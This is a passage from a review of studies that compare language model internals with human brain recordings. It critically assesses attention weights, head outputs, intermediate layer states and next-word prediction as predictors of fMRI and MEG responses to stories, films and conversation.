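Parra's result therefore shows that attention weights are a poor summary of a short sentence. It is weak evidence about running text, where only Lamarre and colleagues have reported a comparison that favours the weights. Because Parra scored each feature set separately, we also can't tell whether adding the weights to the layers would have improved prediction.

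### Word attributions

Attention weights are a poor measure of how important each word is to the model, though they are sometimes read that way. A head can place a large weight on a word whose value vector is close to zero, in which case the word adds almost nothing to the head's output. Attribution methods measure importance more directly, by estimating how much each word in the context affects the model's prediction of the next word.

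Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, applied this idea to GPT-2 and a 12-minute story heard by 27 people. They calculated the importance of the context words for passages of 15 to 90 seconds, and for the longer passages this measure explained responses in the left superior and middle temporal gyri. *Explanations of Large Language Models* extends the test to three models (GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2) and 147 people who listened to stories from the Narratives collection.

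The researchers tried four attribution methods. The two that worked best use gradients, which show how much the score of the actual next word would change if the input vector of an earlier word changed slightly. One method sums the absolute values of these changes. The other multiplies them by the input vector and takes the length of the result. Each word gets ten scores, one for each position it occupies as the ten-word window slides along. The researchers compared these scores with the attention weights, prepared as Lamarre and colleagues had done, and with the hidden states of one layer. The table gives the sizes for GPT-2.

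| Features | Numbers per word | Text the model could use |
|---|---|---|
| Word attributions | 10 | 10 words |
| Attention weights | 1,584, later reduced | 11 words |
| Hidden state, layer 8 | 768 | Up to 1,024 tokens |

Attributions predicted the auditory cortex better than either hidden states or attention weights. They reached about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling in and around Heschl's gyrus, where sound first arrives in the cortex. Hidden states did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, which are more involved in meaning. The attributions also explained some variance beyond controls for loudness, energy in 128 frequency bands and word rate.

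This comparison put the attention weights at a disadvantage relative to the other feature sets. The researchers added five delayed copies of each feature set, which gives GPT-2's attention weights 9,504 columns and Llama 2's 67,584. They then reduced only the attention weights to 20 principal components. With features summed over each TR, the first component is probably word rate. As a check, the researchers also reduced the hidden states to 20 components, and the hidden states' scores fell slightly. The reduction probably lowered the attention weights' scores too, although we can't say by how much. The attention weights also had only 11 words of context, while the hidden states had up to 1,024 tokens. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer attention weights, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

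The attributions had their own advantage, because they can contain information about words that the listener has not heard yet. A word's ten scores include its effect on predictions up to nine words later, but the researchers assigned all ten to the moment of the word itself. They acknowledge this problem but did not control for it.

In their analysis of single layers, they measured how much of a word's contribution passed through each layer's feed-forward block. In the last layer, almost all of it went to the most recent word in the window. Every word therefore got an average score of about 0.1 (one full score averaged over ten positions), and adding up these scores over a TR amounts to counting words. This feature was the best of all the layers in a large share of voxels in every region, including the auditory cortex. Even a feature with a sophisticated derivation can therefore predict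 brain responses simply because it tracks how fast somebody is talking.

### Looking back while reading

Another way to use attention weights is to keep the word pairs that the column averages discard. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, treated every pair of words as a data point. They used recordings of about 50 people who read five short science articles in a scanner, one sentence at a time, while a camera tracked their eyes. In a commentary on the study, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) reports that 15 to 25 per cent of readers' eye movements jump back to earlier words, and compares this to attention heads, which also draw on earlier words to interpret the current one.

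For each pair of words in a sentence, the researchers counted how often a reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one. They predicted this count with a regression on the attention weights in the same direction, using one column per head in the layer. A ten-word sentence has 45 such pairs, and all 148 sentences gave 7,388. Attention matrices grow with sentence length, but here a longer sentence only adds rows to the regression. When the tokenizer split a word, the researchers summed the weights going to its pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They fitted the regression on the first 133 sentences and tested it on the last 15. They then used the attention matrices in a similar way to predict the fMRI signal.

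Before fitting, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* removes some simple patterns that appear in all the models, mainly heavy attention to the first word of the sentence or to the previous word. Its supplement also gives the fMRI results with these patterns left in. Each score below is for the model's best layer and is relative to a ceiling.

| Model | Backward eye movements | fMRI, simple patterns removed | fMRI, full attention matrices |
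|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.179 | 0.384 | 0.639 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.176 | 0.452 | 0.616 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.364 | 0.583 | 0.671 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.387 | 0.586 | 0.665 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 0.406 | 0.624 | 0.700 |

Attention weights from the LLaMA models were about twice as good as those from GPT-2 at predicting where readers look back. This is behavioural evidence that the weights contain something about how people read. Part of the gain may come from having more predictors in the regression, because a layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and a layer of the largest LLaMA has 64. The best layer was also chosen from 80 in the largest LLaMA and from only 12 in the smallest GPT-2. But these differences can't explain the whole gain, since the larger GPT-2 has 25 heads per layer and did no better than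 the smaller one.

In the last two columns, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.639 with the simple patterns left in and 0.384 without them. The difference between the smallest and largest models was 0.06 with the patterns and 0.24 without them. So a large part of what attention matrices predict in the brain comes from rules such as "draw on the previous word", which require no understanding of the sentence. Gao and colleagues doubt that these patterns reflect human thinking, because they found no similar ones in the eye movements. Removing the patterns seems to me the right method, and it should be standard whenever attention weights serve as features.

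Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 people listening to 20 minutes of *The Little Prince* in Chinese. They computed how different the brain patterns were for each pair of words in a paragraph, and predicted these differences from the attention weights. The scores were 0.158 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.199 for one with 70 billion. The distance between two words could produce some of this match, even after the researchers removed the effect of the previous word. Because the BOLD signal is slow, two words spoken within a second of each other will have nearly the same brain pattern, unlike two words half a minute apart. Attention weights also tend to be larger between nearby words. A feature containing only the distance between words would be a simple control.

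All these regressions used attention matrices alone. They show that the weights are related to reading and listening, but the weights might have explained nothing extra if the regressions had also included hidden states.

### Visual attention in films

For films, the closest precedent is a study of pictures. Khosla, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Neural encoding with visual attention*, predicted the average fMRI response of 158 people who watched four films of about 15 minutes each in the Human Connectome Project. They took one frame per second and ran it through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network whose last layers hold 2,048 numbers for each of 23 × 32 = 736 locations in the picture. Film encoders usually average such features over the whole frame. Khosla and colleagues instead gave each location $i$ a weight $a_i$ and predicted the brain from the weighted sum

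$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{736} a_i F_i$$

where $F_i$ is the feature vector at that location and the weights add up to 1.

In one version, the weights came from the viewers' recorded gaze, so the parts of the picture people looked at counted most. With a linear regression, this raised average accuracy by about 40 per cent over no weighting. In another version, a small module learned the weights, with fMRI data from three of the films as its only training signal. On the fourth film, this module did better than no weighting or a fixed preference for the middle of the screen, but not as well as the gaze data.

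The learned weights also resembled the viewers' gaze. Their maps correlated with the gaze maps at 0.40, against 0.35 for a map that always favours the centre and 0.42 for DeepGaze II, a model trained on eye-tracking data. On another common score, the centre map scored higher than the learned one, 0.80 to 0.75. This is still a good result for a module that never received any gaze data.

The study also illustrates that features can contain information without making it usable. Khosla and colleagues tested a version that received the features of all 736 locations without averaging. It had all the information the learned weights could draw on but predicted less accurately, although memory limits forced them to give it a smaller network. With only 2,000 training frames, a model can't easily learn on its own which parts of the picture matter. The attention weights helped by selecting from the hidden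 states, and they were not features in the regression.

These weights have little in common with a language model's apart from the softmax, because they come from a single module that learned directly from brain data, not from a model trained on text. We know of no film study that compares a language model's attention weights with its hidden states, and the results from stories may not carry over to films. Film dialogue comes in short lines with gaps between them, so a window of 11 words can reach back past a silent scene into an unrelated conversation. While the camera stays on the ashes of the letter, there are no new words and so no new attention weights, but the viewer's brain still responds to the scene.

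## What do head outputs and other states inside a layer add?

Head outputs predict fMRI responses to stories about as well as hidden states do, and they let researchers compare individual heads. A layer combines its heads' outputs and adds the result to the hidden state. Researchers can't recover each head's contribution from that sum, so they have to save the head outputs before this step.

### Head outputs against hidden states

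Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, used recordings of 63 people from the Narratives dataset. Eighteen had listened to two stories totaling about 13 minutes, and the other 45 to a single story of the same length. For each TR, the researchers gave BERT-base the words spoken during that TR and the preceding 30 seconds, about 100 tokens. They saved the hidden states and the head outputs, which they call transformations, and averaged both over the words of the current TR.

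Each feature set has 9,216 numbers per TR (768 for each of 12 layers), so neither has a size advantage. The researchers fitted banded ridge regressions for 1,000 parcels, with word rate, speech sounds and silence as separate feature sets, and tested each model on a continuous third of the story.

With all 12 layers in the regression, head outputs predicted responses about as well as hidden states in all ten regions tested, from the auditory cortex to the medial prefrontal cortex. Both did better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations in nine of the ten. Neither predicted responses in the early visual cortex, as expected for people who were only listening. GPT-2 gave similar results.

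This tie could mean that the two sets contain the same information, or different information that is equally useful. In the supplement to Kumar and colleagues' paper, moments of a story that are alike in one set tend to be alike in the other, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.82, so the two sets describe the stories in largely similar ways. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sets are fundamentally different, partly because the average correlation between them is almost exactly zero (−0.004). But the fifth number in a head output and the fifth number in a hidden state represent unrelated things, so they would be uncorrelated even if the two sets were interchangeable.

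Differences were bigger when the researchers analysed one layer at a time. The layer that best predicted each language parcel was, on average, layer 7.2 for head outputs and layer 8.9 for hidden states. Accuracy also changed about twice as much from one layer to the next for head outputs as for hidden states. This makes sense because a hidden state keeps most of what earlier layers added, while a head output contains only what one head has just gathered.

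Kumar and colleagues also measured how well a layer's head outputs predicted brain activity after they removed what the same layer's hidden states could predict. Head outputs explained more unique variance in early layers, and hidden states explained more in late ones. In an early layer, the hidden state of "it" still mostly represents the word "it", so a head output that brings in information from "letter" adds a lot. By layer 9, the hidden state already includes many such additions.

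However, these results compare head outputs only with hidden states from the same layer. Information from a head in layer 3 may still be present in the hidden state at layer 9. The comparison that used all the layers scored each set of features separately, so it doesn't show whether head outputs add anything beyond the hidden states of every layer.

The researchers also reduced each head output to its length, which leaves 144 numbers per TR. The length measures how strongly a head changed the representations of the current words, but not what the change was. The lengths predicted responses better than static word vectors in the temporal lobe but worse in the angular gyrus. They correlated at about 0.8 with word rate, so their part of the prediction could still include some of the effect of word rate, even though the researchers discarded the word-rate part.

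### Slowly changing features

Head outputs change more slowly than hidden states over the course of a story, probably because a head output is a weighted average over many words. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the current TR and the 20 before it, its outputs at two neighbouring TRs share 20 of their 21 parts, so when the words in different TRs are unrelated, the outputs correlate at 20/21, or 0.95. Ten TRs apart, they still correlate at 11/21, or 0.52. A hidden state changes faster because it also contains the current word.

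Slowly changing features call for care because the BOLD signal also changes slowly, and two slow series are more likely to correlate by chance. For example, if successive BOLD values correlate at 0.8, the signal's chance correlation with an unrelated feature over 178 TRs (a third of the single story) is typically about 0.10 when the feature's successive values correlate at 0.3, and about 0.20 when they correlate at 0.95.

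These accidents can raise or lower a score, so they make the scores less reliable but don't raise them on average. Adding listeners has limited value because people who hear the same story share much of their brain response, and an accidental match with that response will appear in many of them at once. The study used only three stories, and more stories would have been a better safeguard than more people.

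A small upward bias is also possible, because the 30-second context brings training words into the features of the first 20 test TRs after a training segment. Features that change just as slowly but contain no language, like those Jia used for films and podcasts, would be a useful control.

### Which heads matter where

To compare heads, Kumar and colleagues measured the size of the weights on each head's 64 numbers in the regression that used all head outputs. This produced 144 values, one per head, for each of the 192 language parcels, describing which heads the parcel's prediction relied on. They then reduced this table with principal component analysis.

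The first two components accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, so the parcels differ mainly in two respects, even though there are 144 heads. If each small region had its own preferred heads, many more components would be needed. Averaging the weights over listeners and stories probably removed some finer differences.

The second component was related to look-back distance, which is how many tokens back a head attends on average. In the invented example "I read the letter and burned it", the head processing "it" gives a weight of 0.65 to "letter", three tokens back, and 0.09 to "burned", one token back. The other four earlier words get about 0.03 each. Multiplying each distance by its weight and summing gives a look-back distance of about 2.6 tokens. In BERT, a quarter of the heads had a distance of more than 30 tokens, which often reaches back several sentences.

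Across the 144 heads, look-back distance correlated with the second component at 0.65. Heads with long distances had more weight in the prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal lobe, and heads with short distances had more weight in posterior temporal areas. This agrees with earlier evidence that frontal and anterior temporal regions combine information over longer stretches of a story. In GPT-2, look-back distance correlated with the first component instead, at 0.77.

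A head's layer mattered less. In BERT, layer correlated most strongly with the ninth component, at 0.45, but that component accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation, since the third to ninth together account for only 3 per cent. The relationship was clearer in GPT-2, where layer had a correlation of 0.60 with the third component.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the regression weights among the heads of each layer and repeated the analysis. The first two components then explained only 17 per cent of the variation, and the highest correlation with look-back distance fell from 0.65 to 0.26. The pattern therefore depends on which weights belong to which head.

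But the shuffling doesn't show why the numbers from one head belong together. A head with a long look-back distance averages over more words, so its output changes more slowly. Frontal regions also tend to respond more slowly than posterior temporal ones, so a regression may give long-distance heads more weight in frontal regions only because both are slow. Shuffling mixes slow and fast numbers, so it would destroy the pattern in this case too. Comparing heads whose outputs change equally slowly but whose look-back distances differ could separate the two explanations. Both could be true, because a region that combines information over a long time will probably also respond slowly.

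Reading studies give mixed evidence on single heads. Parra found that single heads predicted brain responses to isolated sentences less well than whole layers did. This doesn't contradict the tie between heads and layers in stories, because Kumar and colleagues used all the heads together. In OPT-2.7b, Parra's best-scoring model, one head supplies only 80 of a layer's 2,560 numbers.

In the story-reading study by de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, heads in the same layer differed a great deal, and some matched the brain better than the whole layer did. The study used representational similarity analysis without fitted weights, so a whole layer can score lower than one of its heads if its other numbers are irrelevant to the brain. The best head's score may also be partly due to chance, since it is selected from many.

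### Heads and grammar

Some heads in BERT specialise in grammatical relations. For example, some give high attention weights to pairs of a verb and its direct object, such as "read" and "letter" in "I read the letter". Earlier work had identified head 10 in layer 8 as a specialist for direct objects, but head 11 in layer 6 was the best at detecting them in the stories used by Kumar and colleagues. Which head is the specialist seems to depend on the text and on how the heads are tested.

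The researchers asked whether heads that contain more information about grammar also predict brain activity better. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell from its 64 numbers whether a given grammatical relation occurred during a TR. They also measured how well the head's part of the encoding model predicted activity in each region. They then correlated the two scores across the 144 heads for each of 12 relations and ten regions.

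The results differed between regions:

- In the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, the correlations were fairly high for most relations.
- In the posterior temporal cortex, they were high for direct objects, objects of prepositions, and clauses that complete a verb (as in "she said *that he burned it*").
- In the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, only the last of these relations showed a link.
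- In the two medial prefrontal regions, there was almost no link, although the head outputs as a whole predicted activity there.

The link disappeared when the researchers shuffled numbers across heads or replaced BERT with an untrained copy. The untrained copy is an important control for word rate because it received the same words at the same times. A TR with more words is more likely to contain a direct object, so a head that only tracks word rate could score well on both tests. If word rate explained the link, the untrained network would probably have shown some of it too.

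A more general explanation is possible: some heads may contain more information of every kind, and so predict both grammar and brain activity well. This would fit the angular and middle frontal gyri, where the link between the two was similar for many grammatical relations, better than the posterior temporal cortex, where it was selective. Researchers could test this by measuring how well each head encodes something unrelated to grammar, such as the story's topic, and checking whether that is linked as closely to how well the head predicts brain activity.

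GPT-2's links were stronger than BERT's, especially in the inferior frontal gyrus, but varied less between regions. BERT's lack of a strong link in Broca's area is therefore weak evidence that the area has little to do with grammar. It may result from the choice of model, and Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the stories' grammar was too simple to engage the area much.

They also compared each relation with the head that detected it best. The head usually predicted brain activity better than a marker of whether the relation occurred, even after they reduced the head's 64 numbers to one. This may be because the head's number is graded and depends on the meaning of the words. But the marker jumps between 0 and 1, so it changes more abruptly than a head output, and this comparison has the same problem with slow features.

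### Thirteen states in each layer

Head outputs are one of the intermediate results inside a layer. *The Mind's Transformer* (Chen and Sivakumar, 2026) compared 13 of them in 21 language models with 270 million to 123 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-oss families.

| Stage of the layer | States |
|---|---|
| Input | The hidden state entering the layer, and the same state after rescaling |
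| Attention | Queries, keys, values, queries after position encoding, keys after position encoding, head outputs, and the combined output of all heads |
| Feed-forward | The hidden state after attention, the same state after rescaling, the expanded vector inside the feed-forward block, and the block's output |

The fMRI data came from 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English. The researchers averaged the listeners' responses, fitted a ridge regression for each voxel and each state, and tested each one on held-out scanning runs. They then recorded which state predicted each voxel best.

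They report that previously unexplored states explained over 90 per cent of voxels in language and sensory regions better than the commonly used states did. This is weaker evidence against hidden states than it sounds, because any one of 13 candidates will usually lose. If all 13 were equally good and chance decided the winner, a state other than the hidden state would win in about 92 per cent of voxels (12 of 13).

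Chen and Sivakumar counted both the hidden state and the head outputs as states that researchers had already used, so the right chance level is slightly different. By chance, one of the other 11 states would be the best predictor for 11/13 of the voxels, or 85 per cent. The table compares this figure with their results and gives the average accuracy of the hidden state and of the best state for each voxel.

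| Region | Voxels | Won by the other 11 states | Accuracy of the hidden state | Accuracy of the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 25,870 | 83% | 0.275 | 0.296 |
| Language network | 1,740 | 90% | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Auditory cortex | 325 | 96% | 0.407 | 0.475 |

Over the whole brain, the newly explored states won slightly less often than expected by chance. They won somewhat more often in the language network, and the difference was large only in the auditory cortex.

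The two established states also had very different results. Over the whole brain, the head outputs gave the best predictions in 14.3 per cent of voxels, nearly twice the 7.7 per cent expected by chance, while the hidden state did so in only 2.3 per cent. This low share doesn't necessarily make the hidden state a poor choice, because a state with several near-copies can be the best in few voxels even if its score is always close to the best. The rescaled version of the hidden state contains almost the same information, and the hidden state after attention contains much of it.

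The margins are more informative than the number of wins. Choosing the best state for each voxel improved average accuracy in the language network by only 0.017. Chen and Sivakumar chose the winners for their maps by accuracy on the *test* runs, so chance contributes to this gain. The largest of 13 independent, equally good scores is on average 1.67 standard deviations above their mean. Random differences between states with a standard deviation of only 0.010 would therefore produce the whole gain in the language network, and 0.013 would be enough for the whole brain. Differences of this size seem quite possible with about 100 minutes of recordings. In the auditory cortex, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.041, so chance is a much less likely explanation there.

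Chen and Sivakumar also built a prediction method, MindTransformer, that combines features from all 13 states. It chooses the features using only the training runs, so its results don't have this problem. It raised accuracy from 0.356 to 0.467 in Heschl's gyrus. The improvement was 22 per cent in the auditory regions overall, but only 2.6 per cent in the language network. In the angular gyrus, the full combination was slightly less accurate than a single state chosen on the training data (0.409 against 0.419).

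The gain in Heschl's gyrus is larger than the gain from making a language model 456 times bigger, but a bigger text model has little reason to predict the response to sound better, since it never receives any sound. In the language network, where text features are most relevant, the hidden state alone predicted responses nearly as well as all 13 states combined.

### Rotary position encoding and the auditory cortex

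The large gain in the auditory cortex came mainly from one state, the queries after rotary position encoding. Many recent language models use this method to represent word order. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position $p$, a pair $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes

$$(x_1 \cos p\theta - x_2 \sin p\theta,\;\; x_1 \sin p\theta + x_2 \cos p\theta)$$

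where $\theta$ is a fixed rate of rotation that differs from pair to pair.

The rotated queries were the best predictor in 73.9 per cent of auditory voxels, compared with 7.8 per cent for the queries before rotation. In the language network, the rotated queries were best in 9.8 per cent of voxels and the unrotated queries in 19.4 per cent. Chen and Sivakumar describe the auditory result as the first neurobiological validation of rotary encoding.

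This conclusion goes too far, because the comparison is between two states inside the same networks, not between networks with and without rotary encoding. The rotation also gives the regression information about a word's position in the text, which cancels out when the network computes its attention weights. Suppose a query and a key both start as (1, 0), with a rotation of 0.1 radians per token. If the query is at position 20 and the key at position 17, their match is $\cos(0.3) = 0.96$. At positions 220 and 217 it is also 0.96, because rotary encoding is designed to make the match depend only on the distance between the tokens. But the rotated query changes from (−0.42, 0.91) at position 20 to (−1.00, −0.01) at position 220, so a regression on the queries can read out the word's position.

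Position is a known confound at the start of a story. If the model's input restarts with each scanning run, the rotated queries will change in the same way at the start of every run, and the regression can use this pattern to predict responses in a held-out run. The rotation also makes the queries oscillate at both fast and slow rates across the text, which may help the regression follow gradual changes in how strongly the auditory cortex responds to speech.

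As controls, Chen and Sivakumar subtracted the accuracy of random word vectors and, separately, of static word vectors. The gain in Heschl's gyrus remained large (29 per cent and 46 per cent). These controls account for when words occur and for much of what they mean. Like the random vectors in Schrimpf and colleagues' study, however, neither can reveal a position confound. A better control would test how well one fixed vector, rotated by each word's position, predicts auditory cortex responses on its own.

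The same doubt affects another of Chen and Sivakumar's findings. They report that states from early in a layer best predict sensory regions, while states from the feed-forward block best predict regions involved in meaning, much as the cortex processes sound before meaning. To test this, they ordered eight of the states, averaged the positions of the best-predicting states in each region, and fitted a line across four regions from Heschl's gyrus to the middle temporal gyrus. The line fitted fairly well in all five model families, with an $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.79.

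The researchers started the order of eight states at the queries and left out the two input states before them, because the queries were the first states to match early sensory areas consistently. This choice partly accounts for the upward slope. The rotated queries' many wins also lower the auditory cortex's average position, so if those wins come from a position confound, much of the slope does too. Across the three regions of the language network, $R^2$ ranged from 0.00 for Qwen-3 to 1.00 for Llama-3, but a line through three points can easily fit well or badly by chance.

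### Do the patterns hold in other studies?

A related test on the same audiobook gives only partial support. In *Attention-Side Transformer Computations Organize Shared Multilingual Brain Alignment during Naturalistic Story Listening*, Uyar analysed data from 94 people who heard the story in English, French or Chinese, and compared attention states with feed-forward states in two multilingual models. The score was how much better brain responses matched the part of a sentence's representation shared with its translations than the part specific to one language.

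Uyar had predicted that feed-forward states would do better in regions involved in meaning, as Chen and Sivakumar's results would suggest. The opposite happened in all six combinations of model and language. The prediction that attention states would do better in auditory regions held in five of the six, and was significant in four. One of the models, XLM-R, doesn't use rotary encoding, so the auditory preference for attention states may not depend on it. The average differences were only 0.008 in regions involved in meaning and 0.003 in auditory regions. The score also differs from ordinary prediction accuracy, so the reversal doesn't directly refute the earlier result, but it does make it less likely that feed-forward states generally do better in regions involved in meaning.

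The differences between the 13 states are smaller still for conversation. *Transformer intermediate states reveal representational divergence between conversational production and comprehension* (Yamashita and Nishimoto, 2026) analysed fMRI recordings of eight Japanese speakers in natural conversation. The study took the same 13 states from layer 18 of the language model GPT-NeoX, with 1, 4 or 8 seconds of context. It used variance partitioning to separate activity related to speaking from activity related to listening, and counted the voxels that each state predicted best.

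| Context | Most frequent winner for speaking | Most frequent winner for listening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Keys, 11.1% | Combined attention output, 12.3% |
| 4 seconds | Keys after position encoding, 13.6% | Expanded feed-forward vector, 15.3% |
| 8 seconds | Queries, 15.2% | Head outputs, 15.9% |

Yamashita and Nishimoto suggest that keys and queries fit speaking because speakers have to find and select relevant parts of what they have already said. But even the states that were most often the best predictors were best for only 11 to 16 per cent of the voxels, compared with 7.7 per cent if all the states were equally good. For speaking with 4 seconds of context, the top three states were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers call these shares descriptive. They pooled the voxels of all eight people, so a single participant with many well-predicted voxels could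 change the order.

Of these results, the head outputs' lead for listening at 8 seconds fits the story studies best, since a head needs earlier words to draw on. None of these studies used a film. Kumar and colleagues set the features to zero in every TR without speech. In a spoken story this affects only the pauses, but in a film it would remove the head outputs from whole scenes.

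## Which properties of a language model make it predict the brain?

No state inside a layer fits the language regions much better than the hidden state does, so the more promising explanations concern the whole network: how well it predicts the next word, how large it is, how long it has trained, and what information about the text its hidden states contain. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) lists similar properties and points out that they mostly describe a representation as a whole and don't identify which directions in it predict brain activity.

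Most of the evidence comes from comparing many models. This is a weak test, because models that are good at one language task tend to be good at others, so a property can correlate with how well models predict the brain without contributing to it. Fewer studies change one property of a single model and measure again how well it predicts the brain. This is a stronger test, although changing only one property is hard.

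### Next-word prediction or generally useful features?

The 2021 comparison of 43 language models made next-word prediction the best-known candidate. Some researchers took its results as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and learns from its errors. That comparison used shuffled splits, but the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit also appears in cleaner data. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) compared 97 representations from 14 models, including GPT-2, BERT, static word vectors and translation networks, using fMRI from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. A representation's accuracy at predicting fMRI responses to a separate test story correlated at 0.847 with how well a linear regression could predict the next word from that representation.

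Antonello and Huth doubt that we can learn much about the brain from this. They suggest that learning to predict the next word is just one way for a network to find features that are useful for many purposes. To measure general usefulness, they trained a small linear network to reproduce each representation from static word vectors through a bottleneck of 20 numbers. They then tried to predict the other representations from those 20 numbers and compared the results in pairs. If one representation's numbers gave the smaller error on 75 per cent of test samples, it scored 0.75/0.25 = 3 against the other. They averaged these scores to measure generality.

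Generality correlated with brain accuracy at 0.864, slightly but not significantly higher than next-word prediction did. A third score, which measured only how well each representation predicted the internal representations of an English-to-German translation network, correlated with brain accuracy at 0.780. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so this correlation is unlikely to mean that their brains were translating the podcasts.

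The German example is a convincing argument against inferring a brain mechanism from a correlation across models. It is an equally strong argument against inferring that generality is the explanation, which Antonello and Huth acknowledge is unproven. The 97 representations are also far from independent, and one that resembles most of the others will transfer well to them.

Antonello and Huth's other test uses a single network, GPT-2 Small. It follows the usual pattern, with the best fit to the brain at layer 9 of 12 and the best next-word prediction at the last layer. When they put both layers into one regression, layer 12 did not significantly improve on layer 9's fit anywhere in the cortex. If some region represented the listener's guess about the next word, layer 12 should have improved the fit there, because it is the layer closest to the network's output. The test could have missed a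 small contribution, because two layers with four delays make 6,144 columns for only 9,189 brain images. The brain might also predict ideas instead of words, but Antonello and Huth consider this version of the theory too vague to test.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) starts by predicting the brain responses of people listening to stories from surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. Adding selected features from language models improved the predictions, so surprisal alone doesn't explain how well language models predict the brain. A small set of these features recurred across the language regions.

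### Brain activity before a word begins

Another argument for prediction in the brain doesn't depend on comparing models. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes inside the skull while people listened to a story. A word's static vector predicted the signal up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, made a related argument from fMRI recordings of 304 story listeners by adding information about upcoming words to a language model's features.

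A regression that uses the vector for an upcoming word can make the brain appear to anticipate that word even when it does not, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" can predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which the listener has just heard.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, used MEG recordings of people listening to stories to test whether brain activity before a word begins is evidence that the brain predicts the word. They found both of the usual signs of prediction. A word's vector could be used to predict the MEG signal before the word began, and this worked better for predictable words. They then replaced the brain signal with two things that cannot predict upcoming words,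 the static vectors of the earlier words and the sound of the speech. Both signs appeared again, although in one of the MEG datasets the sound didn't show the effect of predictability. Removing repeated word pairs, an earlier safeguard, made no difference. Subtracting the part of each vector that could be predicted from the previous word removed the effect in the vectors, but not in the sound.

These controls show that this method would give similar results whether or not the brain makes predictions. Antonello's (2026) commentary on the study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls encoding models correlational and recommends supplementing them with experiments that test causes. The same doubt applies to the fMRI result, since information about a future word may improve the fit only because it also describes the words around it.

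### Holding next-word prediction constant

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, changed GPT-2 models directly. Their brain data were the recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*. They made two changes:

- **Scrambling.** They shuffled the 20 words of each input, which harms next-word prediction and information about word order but leaves the words themselves the same.
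- **Stimulus-tuning.** They trained the model further on other parts of the chapter, which improved both its next-word prediction and its fit to the brain.

They then stopped the extra training at a point where scrambling reduced next-word accuracy equally in the tuned and original models. If brain fit depended only on individual words and next-word prediction, scrambling should also reduce it equally in both models. Suppose scrambling instead lowers the original model's correlation from 0.060 to 0.050 and the tuned model's from 0.068 to 0.054. The difference between the two drops, 0.014 − 0.010 = 0.004, must then come from something else, such as how words combine.

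Merlin and Toneva found that some brain fit in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus consistently remained after accounting for next-word accuracy. Their calculation assumes that brain fit rises linearly with next-word accuracy. The correlation between the two was only 0.61 in their data, so some of the remainder could come from a nonlinear relationship. The effect also shrank in larger models, probably because one chapter is too little text to teach them much.

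### Which words each prediction depends on

If language models fit the brain mainly because they predict the next word, their brain fit and their next-word predictions should depend on the same words in the text. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, tested this with the *Harry Potter* recordings and five small language models. They gave each model 640 words of context and used gradients to estimate how much each word affected the error in predicting brain activity and the error in predicting the next word. Earlier studies had used such word attributions as features in an encoding model, but this study used them to explain an encoding model's predictions.

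For each task, the researchers took the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total attribution. They then divided the number of words the two sets shared by the number of distinct words across both. Two sets of ten words with three in common would score 3/17, or 0.18. For sets covering the top 10 per cent of attribution or less, the overlap was about 0.16, compared with close to zero by chance. Brain prediction and next-word prediction therefore used largely different words. The pattern was the same for people reading stories from *The Moth*.

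Next-word prediction relied more on words that carry grammatical information and on words at the very beginning and end of the context, while brain prediction relied more on meaning and on story features such as characters and dialogue. At a looser threshold of 60 per cent, about 33 per cent of the annotated words were important for brain prediction and about 20 per cent for next-word prediction. But brain prediction spread its attribution over more words in the middle and late layers, so a larger share of almost any category would count as important for it.

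Part of the difference comes from comparing the prediction of a single upcoming word with the brain's response to about 16 words read over eight seconds. We would expect a wider spread of important words for the brain response even if the brain did nothing but predict. The brain's response is also noisy, so the overlap could not reach 1 in practice. Measuring the overlap between the important words for two readers of the same chapter would show how high this score can go. The result is good evidence against a simple equivalence between the two tasks, but the figure of 0.16 probably exaggerates how different they are.

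### Size

In 2023, Antonello and colleagues found that larger models better predicted brain responses to podcast stories. Accuracy rose by about 15 per cent from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with a fitted gain of 4.4 per cent for each tenfold increase. These figures don't quite agree, since the fitted gain would give only about 10 per cent over this range. Using brain data from ten times as many training stories raised accuracy far more, by 122 per cent.

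Predictions stopped improving with model size beyond 30 billion weights. At that size the delayed features also begin to outnumber the brain images, so the regression, rather than the models, may be what limits the predictions.

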